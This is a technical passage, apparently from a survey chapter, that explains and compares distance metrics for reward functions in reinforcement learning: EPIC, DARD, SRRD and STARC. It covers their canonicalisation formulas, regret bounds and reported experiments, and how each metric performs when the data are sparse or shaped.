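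The evaluator draws S′ independently of s and A, so the averages include transitions that the environment may never produce, on which a learned reward can be arbitrary. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that part of the shaping can also remain when the data lack some of the transitions that the averages require.

### From correlation to distance

The second step needs a coverage distribution, which determines how much weight each transition gets. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards over this distribution, the EPIC distance is

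D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. The scale is not linear. For example, a distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98, and a distance of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.5.

In the two-state example, with all four transitions equally likely, the correlation between the raw rewards R and R′ is 0.88, which gives a Pearson distance of about 0.25. After canonicalisation the correlation is 1, so the EPIC distance is 0. The EPIC distance from R to 100R is also 0, while the distance from R to −R is 1. Under the L2 distance, however, −R was closer to R than either of the equivalent rewards, R′ and 100R.

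The square root makes the distance satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose rewards A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B and C also have 0.5, and A and C have −0.5. Without the square root or the division by 2, the distances would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the distance from A to C would be greater than the sum of the other two. With the formula above, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.87. Gleave and colleagues show that EPIC is half the L2 distance between the two rewards after canonicalising them and rescaling each to the same size, and L2 distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

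### The regret bound

A small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward. If π_R and π_R̂ are optimal for R and R̂, then

J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_R̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × D_EPIC(R, R̂) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution. K is a constant such that, at every time step, the probability of any transition under either optimal policy is at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and there is no guarantee.

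The proof also explains the 16:

1. The average absolute difference between the two standardised rewards is at most 2D_EPIC.
2. Replacing one standardised reward by the other changes the value of either optimal policy by at most K / (1 − γ) times that average difference. The regret involves two such changes, which gives 4K × D_EPIC / (1 − γ).
3. Converting back to the original scale multiplies this by the size of the canonical reward, ‖C(R)‖₂, which is at most 4‖R‖₂.

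The bound also holds in untested environments, as long as K is large enough for the optimal policies there. A rollout measures regret only in the environment where it is run.

The bound is usually too loose to certify a reward. In the two-state example, with the agent starting in X, an optimal policy makes one particular transition with certainty at each step, and the coverage distribution gives every transition a probability of 1/4, so K is 4. With ‖R‖₂ at 0.5 and γ at 0.5, the bound is 64 × D_EPIC. No policy can have a regret above 1.33, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.021, which means a correlation above 0.999.

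The bound is looser for larger problems because, with uniform coverage, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 50,000 for 100 states and 5 actions. If every reward is 1 or −1, the regret cannot exceed 2 / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1 / (8K), or 0.0000025. Leaving out impossible transitions lowers K, but those transitions may become possible in a new environment.

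Some of the looseness is avoidable. In our example, shaping R into R′ triples ‖R‖₂ and therefore the bound, although regret is the same under both rewards. An evaluator can stop at the second step of the proof and multiply by ‖C(R)‖₂ itself, which is 0.28 here. This lowers the bound from 64 × D_EPIC to about 8.9 × D_EPIC, which is informative when D_EPIC is below 0.15.

For continuous states and actions, Gleave and colleagues replace K with a measure of how far probability in the coverage distribution must move to match the distribution of the optimal policies. They must also assume that rewards change gradually between similar transitions. Without this assumption, two rewards could differ only on the single path an optimal policy takes, which may have zero probability under the coverage distribution.

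The bound is only an upper limit on regret, so a large EPIC distance does not imply large regret. For example, if the agent's actions do not affect the next state and rewards depend only on the states, every policy has the same value and regret is zero at any EPIC distance. Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC can also fail to detect some regret.

### What the triangle inequality saves

Estimating an EPIC distance takes millions of reward evaluations or more. The experiments with larger state spaces sampled 32,768 transitions and compared each with 32,768 random state–action pairs, which comes to about 1.07 billion evaluations. Even a quick version with 4,096 of each needs 16.8 million. This is practical when the reward is a small program but impossible when each evaluation requires a person's judgement.

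The proxy described earlier helps here because evaluators need human judgements only to fit it. But if R is a human judgement, they can't calculate the distance between the proxy and R by the standard procedure, so they have to argue that the proxy is close. The proxy's error also limits how finely they can rank learned rewards. If the proxy is 0.10 away from R, and two learned rewards are 0.05 and 0.12 away from the proxy, either one could be closer to R.

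### Two baselines

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives of their own. The first, episode return correlation (ERC), computes the return of each logged episode under both rewards and applies EPIC's Pearson distance to the returns. It is easy to implement and needs only one evaluation of each reward per step. ERC quantifies a comparison that earlier researchers had made with scatter plots of the same returns.

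ERC ignores shaping if every episode starts in the same state and never ends, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. With random starting states, the change can depend on where the episode starts. In the two-state example, R and R′ give identical returns from X, but R′ gives 2 less from Y. With equal weight on the five trajectories we compared earlier, three from X and two from Y, the ERC distance between these equivalent rewards is 0.37.

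A larger potential can produce almost any answer:

| Rewards compared | Potential of Y in each | Correct distance | ERC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and R | 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.37 |
| R and R | 100 and −100 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| R and −R | 100 and 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, the starting state affects the returns far more than the agent's actions do, so the correlation mostly measures whether both potentials have the same sign.

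The other baseline, nearest point in the equivalence class (NPEC), finds the smallest distance from R to any reward equivalent to R̂. It then divides this by the distance from R to the nearest reward equivalent to zero, so the result doesn't depend on the scale of R. The search adjusts only R̂, because shrinking both rewards towards zero would make any two look identical.

NPEC is not symmetric. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent stays forever in whichever of two states it starts in, so shaping has no effect. One reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another is 1 in both. Halving the first reward gives 0 and 1, which differs from the second reward by 0.5 on average. But every positive multiple of the second reward differs from the first by at least 1 on average. The NPEC distance is therefore 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the argument for using a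 proxy no longer works.

In large environments, NPEC also has to find the best potential by training a neural network. Because the search may stop early, the estimated distance can be far off and sometimes exceeds 1, the theoretical maximum.

### Tests on hand-written rewards

These weaknesses appear in the PointMass task, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. One reward gives 1 near the middle, and another adds a shaping term that depends on the distance to the middle. The two rewards are equivalent, but the distance between them was 0.56 under ERC and 0.58 under NPEC, compared with less than 0.001 under EPIC.

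The quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons in PointMass, and the full version took just under two hours. NPEC took over eight hours. Training policies on the rewards would have taken about four hours with only three runs per reward.

On the small grid described earlier, the rewards Path and Cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The calculation used only moves that succeed, in an environment where the two rewards have the same optimal policy. The distance is still above zero because EPIC compares the rewards on all of these moves, including those the optimal policy would not make.

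EPIC was not always better than ERC. In Hopper, EPIC gave distances of about 0.71 between every reward for running and every reward for backflips, while ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. Gleave and colleagues suggest that ERC can be useful when rewards have similar shaping, but warn against relying on it alone.

### Tests on learned rewards

The main test was PointMaze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers used three coverage distributions: runs of a random policy, runs of an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with 5% probability at each step. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward.

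| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, from states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, from states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column, and each distance varies by less than a factor of two. NPEC was much less stable. Its distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the first AIRL reward as for the preference reward when the data came from the random policy, but only twice as large when the data came from the expert.

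The distances also match the returns reported earlier, since new policies trained on the two close rewards did well and those trained on the AIRL rewards did badly. This held in the test maze, where the wall is in a different place, although the distances were computed in the training maze. The second AIRL reward's distance is above 0.71 in every column, which means its canonical form is negatively correlated with that of the true reward, yet its generator performed well.

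This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only four learned rewards, which fall into two groups so far apart that any reasonable distance would probably separate them. The test gives less support to finer distinctions, because policies trained on the preference reward did better in the test maze than those trained on the label-fitted reward, even though the label-fitted reward was closer to the true one. Both of these rewards also had an advantage over AIRL. They learned from transitions drawn from the coverage distribution and labelled using the true reward, while AIRL learned from expert demonstrations. In a further experiment that measured rewards at many points during their training, the distances closely followed the regret of policies trained on those rewards.

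The researchers also tested deliberately bad coverage distributions. When they confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance of the label-fitted reward rose from about 0.03 to 0.705, which indicates almost no correlation, and it ranked below the preference reward. Data from a policy that heads for the wrong corner reversed the order of the two AIRL rewards. Two distributions of randomly combined states and actions, many of them physically impossible, increased the smaller distances but did not change the ranking.

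### Mirage and the limits of black-box tests

Gleave's team designed Mirage, a reward that overvalues one remote state, to make these distances misleadingly low. With data from the random policy, its distance is 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward. With expert data, its distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself, which is above 0 because of sampling error. Only data from the mixture of the two policies reveals the flaw, because the expert gets the agent past the wall and the random steps then take it off the path to the goal.

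The 95% interval for the random-policy estimate was a warning sign. It runs from 0.003 to 0.035, a width nearly twice the estimate, while the intervals for the learned rewards are within 1% of their estimates. A few rare transitions probably account for nearly all of Mirage's distance, and some samples contain more of them than others. If the samples contained none, an evaluator would not see this warning.

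The same problem affects any black-box test, meaning one that uses only the rewards a function outputs and not how it computes them. Suppose a reward is wrong only in a region that makes up one in a million transitions under the test distribution. A sample of 32,768 transitions will miss that region 97% of the time. If the sample does include a transition from the region, it will barely change the correlation unless the error is huge. But a policy trained on the reward may spend all its time there, because training moves the policy toward whatever the reward overvalues.

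Rollouts are also black-box tests. They exposed Mirage because training led new policies to the remote state. But a rollout cannot reveal an error that its policy doesn't reach, so Path and Cliff look the same when every move succeeds. The mixture would also miss a fault in any place that neither the expert nor the random steps reach. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which reduces the risk, but the evaluator has to guess which transitions will be plausible after deployment.

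### When there is no reference reward

EPIC measures the distance between two rewards, so an evaluator can use it to judge how good R̂ is only if the other reward is R or close to it. Benchmarks include such a reference, but developers who learn a reward because nobody could write one down usually don't have one. The two substitutes mentioned earlier are a proxy trained on a large body of human data and clusters of rewards learned by different methods.

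Gleave and colleagues also suggest examining one member of a cluster with interpretability methods, which study how a model computes its output, and using the regret bound to extend some of the findings to the other members. This would avoid the limits of black-box testing for that member, but the bound is so loose that the others would have to be extremely close to it for the findings to carry over.

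A benchmark's reference reward can also be a poor guide to what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. When the task was walking or crawling, scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reference reward as the best learned policies. A learned reward at distance zero from that reference would have the same fault.

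### Recent uses

Researchers who use EPIC now often compute it only on successful behaviour. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) introduces REDS, which learns rewards for robot arms from videos, and computes its EPIC distance on runs of a policy trained from expert demonstrations. On four Meta-World tasks, REDS has a distance of 0.47 to 0.54 from the hand-written reward. This is lower than the 0.56 to 0.71 of the three earlier methods, but still corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.6. On a furniture assembly task, REDS has a distance of 0.07, and the other methods have distances of 0.60 or more. However, the reference there is the division of the task into stages, and REDS learns from demonstrations that people have divided in this way.

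Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use EPIC in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* to score predictions of how close a text-based agent is to its goal. Their benchmark has 2,454 trajectories, both successful and failed, from five environments, including household tasks and online shopping. They skip canonicalisation and use the Pearson distance directly because the rewards depend only on the state. This is valid because if R(s, a, s′) = g(s′), canonicalisation only subtracts the average of g, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation.

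The distance is calculated within each trajectory and then averaged, so the score measures whether predictions rise and fall at the right moments, but not whether the predictor rates successful attempts above failed ones. A reward model trained on examples from all five environments scored 0.28. Models trained on only one environment scored between 0.48 and 0.60 overall, similar to the 0.54 of a simple monotonic baseline.

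*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closer to independently testing whether EPIC predicts training success. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward for four such systems, using 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. On ten Meta-World tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 for three systems and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four locomotion and reaching tasks, they were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

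All the systems therefore wrote rewards much closer to the reference than chance. But among these rewards, distance did not predict how well the trained policy scored. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the Meta-World tasks and +0.08 on the others. A useful distance would give a clearly negative correlation. Further rounds of revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference on Meta-World. Of 40 combinations of system and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

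This result limits the claim that EPIC predicts policy performance but doesn't refute it. The comparison leaves out the rewards that each round rejected, so it covers a narrower range of quality than the PointMaze test did. On six of the ten Meta-World tasks, existing systems already score close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to predict. The transitions came only from a competent policy, but a reward must also guide a policy that is still training and often failing. EPIC also ignores shaping by design, so it cannot detect differences in how easy two rewards are to learn from.

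## DARD and SRRD: comparing rewards only where there is data

To remove shaping, EPIC averages a reward over moves from any state to any other, including moves that can never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable on such moves. For example, the learned reward for a home robot teleporting across a room could be almost any number, because nothing similar happened in training. In EPIC's averages, these numbers can outweigh the differences that matter. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), takes the next states from a model of the environment.

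### How DARD removes shaping

DARD's canonical reward is

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ].

A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s under the transition model, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The final step computes the same Pearson distance as in EPIC. The table shows how the terms change and what shaping by a potential Φ adds to each.

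| Term | Moves under EPIC | Moves under DARD | Added by Φ under DARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | The recorded move | The recorded move | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S″)] | From s′ to any state | From s′ to a state that can follow it | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | From s to any state | From s to a state that can follow it | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| −γE[R(S′, A, S″)] | From any state to any state | From a state that can follow s to one that can follow s′ | γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)] |

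The last column adds up to 0 for any transition model, even a wrong one.

The last term can still include impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′. Suppose a robot in a corridor with 101 positions moves one place left, one place right or not at all, with equal probability, and we want the canonical reward for moving from position 50 to 51. S′ is then 49, 50 or 51, and S″ is 50, 51 or 52. Three of the nine combinations are jumps of two or three places, which the robot cannot make. Under EPIC, with all positions equally likely, about 97% of the pairs in this term are impossible, and some span the whole corridor. Replacing S″ in DARD's last term with a state that follows S′ would usually leave some shaping, because the average potential of that state would differ from that of S″ in the second term.

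### Tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among randomly moving balls. The other task is a version of Reacher, the robot arm described earlier. They also trained policies on each reward and measured the policies' returns under the true reward. The distances in the table were calculated from data collected with random actions.

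| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped reward on possible moves, noise elsewhere | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression on shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
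| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the reward with noise on impossible moves are as good as those trained on the shaped reward, and the noisy reward's DARD distance is 0. Its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls is 0.642, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18. This large distance is correct by EPIC's own standard, since the noise would matter if those moves became possible. Wulfe and colleagues accept that someone who doesn't know the dynamics could reasonably treat the two rewards as different.

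The learned rewards are a more practical test. In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward has an EPIC distance of 0.690, which indicates almost no correlation with the true reward, yet policies trained on it do well. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on randomly combined states, actions and next states, to match the moves in EPIC's averages, and the distance fell to 0.014. Only the training data had changed, so this is good evidence that impossible moves caused the high distance.

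In Reacher, with data from random actions, EPIC ranks the preference reward (0.165) above the regression reward (0.182), although the preference reward leads to a return of only 32.8 and the regression reward to 82.3. With expert data, the two EPIC distances are too close to separate. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly with both kinds of data. But with random actions, its distances are 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, which correspond to correlations of 0.992 and 0.995, so an evaluator who saw only the 0.064 would have no reason to expect a bad policy.

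Both tasks also suit DARD. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers chose network inputs, such as squared distances, that would make errors on impossible moves likely. They lengthened Reacher's time step and added a reward for reaching the goal so that nearby moves would have clearly different rewards. EPIC had worked well on learned rewards in PointMaze. Wulfe and colleagues suggest this is because the true reward there doesn't depend on the next state, so a learned reward tends to ignore it too, and an impossible next state does little harm.

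They also tried 128 rewards for Reacher with random weights on distance, effort and reaching the goal. Small DARD distances generally coincided with high returns. Some of the exceptions were rewards that gave the agent little guidance before it reached the goal, and these needed more training than the experiment allowed.

### Errors in the transition model

For these results, the researchers used Reacher's own simulator and a constant-velocity model of the balls. They repeated the comparison with neural networks trained to predict the next state. Most distances barely changed. For example, the preference reward's distance in Bouncing Balls went from 0.110 to 0.108. DARD only needs predictions one step ahead, so errors don't build up as they do when a model simulates a whole trajectory.

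The exception was Reacher with expert data, where the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference reward's from 0.251 to 0.210. An expert keeps the arm near the target, where a tiny movement can determine whether it earns the goal reward. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, which put the arm clearly outside the goal area, where rewards are easier to predict. This made the learned rewards look more accurate than they were.

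A model can also leave out the most important events. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare in its training data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a distance of 0, unless the comparison data include collisions. The distance can also be too large if the model predicts impossible states on which the rewards disagree.

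### Smooth rewards and small time steps

DARD did poorly on PointMaze. A reward fitted to the true one had a DARD distance of 0.195 with random actions and 0.480 with expert data, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 under EPIC. When the researchers made each time step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

We can see why with a reward g(s′) that depends only on the state reached. EPIC subtracts the average of g over all states, while DARD subtracts its average over the states that can follow s. If g changes smoothly and each step is short, the states that can follow s all have nearly the same reward, so subtracting their average leaves little except errors in the learned reward.

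Suppose g is minus the distance to a goal, positions are spread evenly over a metre, and each step moves the agent one centimetre towards or away from the goal. Suppose also that the learned reward has an independent error at each position, with a standard deviation of one centimetre. Its distance from the true reward is then 0.02 under EPIC and 0.30 under DARD. With steps of five centimetres, the DARD distance falls to 0.07. Wulfe and colleagues therefore recommend DARD only where some nearby moves have clearly different rewards.

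### What DARD gives up

EPIC's regret bound can still apply after the dynamics change, whereas DARD assumes the dynamics will stay roughly the same. With a faster motor, the robot in the corridor could make jumps that were impossible before, and a reward at DARD distance 0 from the true reward might be pure noise on those jumps.

DARD has no regret bound even when the dynamics stay the same. Skalse and colleagues point out that its last term depends on s and s′ jointly, which a potential-shaping term cannot, so the canonical reward may rank policies differently from the original. They worry that two rewards could have a small DARD distance but a large regret.

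For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two corridors, each of which leads to a room and then back to the start. Under both R and R̂, entering the left corridor gives a reward of 1 and entering the right one gives 0. Under R, entering the left room gives 10 and entering the right room gives 0, while R̂ swaps these two values. These rewards depend only on the state reached, so DARD compares each move with the alternatives from the same state. At the start, this gives 0.5 for going left and −0.5 for going right. Everywhere else it gives 0, because only one move is available.

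The canonical rewards are therefore identical on every possible move, and the DARD distance is 0. But if γ is 0.9, the best policy under R̂ always goes right, which is the worst policy under R. So no regret bound that shrinks to 0 with the DARD distance can hold here. The EPIC distance, computed from a random policy's data, is 0.79.

Skalse and colleagues also show that impossible transitions can affect DARD. In their example, three states form a cycle, and every action leads to the next state. Two reward functions both give 0 for these transitions. For impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Every policy earns 0 under both reward functions, so a distance that takes the dynamics into account should be 0. With γ at 0.9 and all states and actions equally likely, the DARD distance is 0.998.

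This result depends on how Skalse and colleagues define DARD. They draw s and s′ independently when computing the final correlation, so the comparison directly includes impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and used recorded moves in their experiments. On recorded moves from the cycle, both canonical rewards are always 0, so the correlation is undefined.

The objection still applies to recorded moves in other environments because of DARD's last term. In the corridor with 101 positions, suppose a learned reward matches the true reward on every possible move but gives −9 for each impossible jump, where the true reward gives 0. The last term then raises the learned canonical reward by 3γ for moving one place and by 2γ for standing still, so the canonical rewards no longer match. Wulfe and colleagues think a similar effect explains why the ordinary regression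 reward in Reacher has a higher DARD distance (0.050) than the one trained on shuffled data (0.031).

DARD probably improves on EPIC mainly by avoiding unreliable reward values, rather than by tracking regret better. When Skalse and colleagues compared distances with regret in randomly generated environments, the correlation was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. They generated the rewards at random instead of learning them, so the experiment couldn't test how either distance handles learned rewards outside their training distribution.

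### When most of the rewards are missing

DARD assumes that the evaluator can compute the reward for any move the model predicts. Sometimes the evaluator has reward values only for recorded transitions, which may cover a small fraction of all possible pairs of states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 different transitions, however long it runs.

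EPIC's usual estimate divides each sum of rewards by the number of transitions that should be there, so a missing reward counts as 0. The paper demonstrates the effect with eight states and one action. Each reward is 1 plus random shaping, with potentials between −20 and 20, so the canonical reward should always be 0, and it was when every transition was available. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimate for one transition had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

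The error comes from residual shaping, the part of the shaping that canonicalisation fails to remove. If a fraction u of the required transitions from s′ and a fraction v of those from s are available, the residual includes

γ(1 − u)Φ(s′) − (1 − v)Φ(s).

When both fractions are 0, this is the original shaping term, so canonicalisation has removed nothing. Dividing by the number of available transitions would remove Φ(s) and Φ(s′) but leave the average potentials of the next states, which differ between transitions.

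### The terms that SRRD adds

The paper's solution is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds four terms to cancel those averages:

C_SRRD(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) ].

The states come from the recorded transitions:

- S₁ follows s′, and S₅ follows S₁.
- S₂ follows s and is not a terminal state, and S₆ follows S₂.
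- S₃ is any state in which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ follows S₃.

The first three terms in the expectation remove Φ(s) and Φ(s′) but leave the average of γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄). Each added term cancels one part of this remainder.

| Added term | Potential it cancels | Potential it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₁) | γ³Φ(S₅) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γΦ(S₂) | −γ²Φ(S₆) |
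| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₃) | γ²Φ(S₆) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ²Φ(S₄) | −γ³Φ(S₅) |

The potentials in the last column cancel, so no shaping remains if all the required rewards are available. The last two terms pair states that may never follow each other, so many of their rewards can be missing. They are rarely all missing, though. The S₃ states include the S₂ states, whose transitions to S₆ are in the data, and the S₄ states likewise include the S₁ states. If every state can lead to every other and the data are complete, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all give the same canonical reward.

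None of SRRD's added terms depends on s and s′ together, so SRRD avoids one of the objections to DARD. In the example with two corridors and two rooms, the SRRD distance is 0.79 if the evaluator knows all the rewards. The paper also proves an upper bound on regret that goes to 0 as the SRRD distance does.

The paper's theorem about missing data is less convincing. It bounds the residual shaping relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The theorem assumes that the two rewards are equivalent, that both samples contain the same transitions, and that almost all the missing transitions are between states that do not normally follow each other.

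In the worst case, however, all three methods can leave up to 2M of shaping. The bounds differ because the proof divides 2M by Z times the number of terms that remain, which is 2 for EPIC, 3 for DARD and 6 for SRRD. A formula with more terms therefore gets a smaller bound even if it removes no more shaping. The paper acknowledges that the bounds may not predict which method works best in practice.

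SRRD and DARD also take more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 sampled state–action pairs, they can require on the order of a billion reward evaluations, compared with a million for EPIC.

### How SRRD performed

The experiments are better evidence. In one, the researchers compared rewards with shaped versions of themselves on a 20 × 20 grid and in a simplified Bouncing Balls task, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD came close to 0 with less data than DARD or EPIC needed. When agents could move only to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC did hardly better than a comparison without canonicalisation. But this test cannot show whether a method's distances are too low, so a method that always returned 0 would get a perfect score.

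A second experiment tested whether the distances could group rewards from the same agent and separate those from different agents. The researchers created agents with different behaviour and computed several rewards for each, either with a hand-written formula or by inverse reinforcement learning from the agent's trajectories. A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicted which agent each reward came from, using its distances to labelled examples. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for some of the 28 combinations of task and reward type. StarCraft II is a strategy game, Robomimic is a collection of robot manipulation data, and MIMIC-IV is a set of records from a Boston hospital. PTIRL is another inverse reinforcement learning method.

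| Task | Source of reward | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Hand-written | 69.8% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| StarCraft II | Game score | 65.5% | 67.4% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| StarCraft II | AIRL | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Robomimic | AIRL | 85.9% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | AIRL | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | PTIRL | 58.9% | 61.4% | 60.3% | 60.9% |

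SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. Its average lead was 3.8 percentage points over EPIC and 3.6 over DARD, so DARD was only slightly more accurate than EPIC when most rewards were missing. SRRD's lead tended to be larger for hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped. Learned rewards may also differ in ways that no potential function can describe, and SRRD doesn't remove those differences.

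Recognising an agent is also a different task from judging a learned reward. Rewards from the same agent may share quirks of its data that make them easy to recognise but hardly affect a policy trained on those rewards. Wulfe and colleagues checked DARD against the returns of newly trained policies, but neither of these experiments checks SRRD that way.

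## STARC: distances that bound regret from both sides

EPIC gives an upper bound on regret, but the bound grows with the size of the reward and covers only optimal policies. DARD has no such bound. Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, that give both upper and lower bounds on regret in proportion to the distance. These bounds apply to one environment, with fixed transition probabilities and discount factor.

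### Regret over all pairs of policies

In the earlier example, outcomes A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 0 under R and 10, 0 and 6 under R̂, so fully optimising R̂ has zero regret. But a half-trained policy that reaches A 60% of the time and B 40% has a value of 6 under R̂, the same as a policy that always reaches C. Under R, the first policy is worth 8.4 and the second 0, so training on R̂ could replace the first with the second and lose 84% of the difference between the best and worst possible values under R.

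To capture such losses, Skalse's team consider every pair of policies for which R̂ rates the second at least as high as the first. The worst-case regret W is the largest value, over all such pairs, of

[J_R(π) − J_R(π′)] / [max J_R − min J_R], where J_R̂(π′) ≥ J_R̂(π).

The denominator is the range of returns, which is the difference in return between the best and worst policies under R. A loss has to be judged relative to this range, because a loss of 10 is trivial if the range is 10,000 but the largest possible if the range is 10.

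A distance d between rewards can then have two properties:

- **Soundness.** There is a constant U such that W ≤ U × d for every pair of rewards.
- **Completeness.** There is a positive constant L such that W ≥ L × d for every pair of rewards. If both rewards give every policy the same value, d must also be 0.

A sound distance ensures that worst-case regret isn't large when two rewards are very close, and a complete one ensures that it isn't tiny when they are far apart. U and L may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

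### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC metric has three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** A linear function c maps each reward to a standard form. Two rewards must have the same form exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. **Normalise.** Divide the canonical reward by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. The size can be any norm, such as the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm or the range of returns.
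3. **Measure.** Compute the distance between the two results with a norm, or with a metric that stays within constant factors of one. The angle between them also works.

EPIC and DARD have similar steps, but their first step removes only shaping. Skalse's team give a simple function that also removes S′-redistribution, which they call Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It uses the value function V_π of any fixed policy π, which is the expected return from each state under the reward in question:

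c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV_π(S′) − V_π(s) ], where S′ follows the transition probabilities.

Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution, leaving only the expected reward for each state and action. The value function removes potential shaping, because shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V_π(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the terms that the shaping added. The result is Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action.

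We can check this on the two equivalent rewards R and R′ from the environment with states X and Y, where γ is 0.5. Under R, a policy that picks its moves at random has V(X) = 0.75 and V(Y) = 0.25, so the canonical reward for moving from X to Y is 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.375. Under R′, V(X) is still 0.75 but V(Y) is −1.75, so the canonical reward is 2 − 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.375 again. EPIC also gave 0.375, because each action here has only one outcome and the random policy moves to both states equally often.

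### Opposite rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.005

VAL and EPIC give different results when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and two actions, a and b, each equally likely to lead to either state. Under both R₁ and R₂, action a gives +100 if it leads to X and −100 if it leads to Y, and action b gives the reverse. These rewards average 0, so they don't affect the value of any policy. R₁ also adds 1 whenever the agent takes action a, and R₂ subtracts 1.

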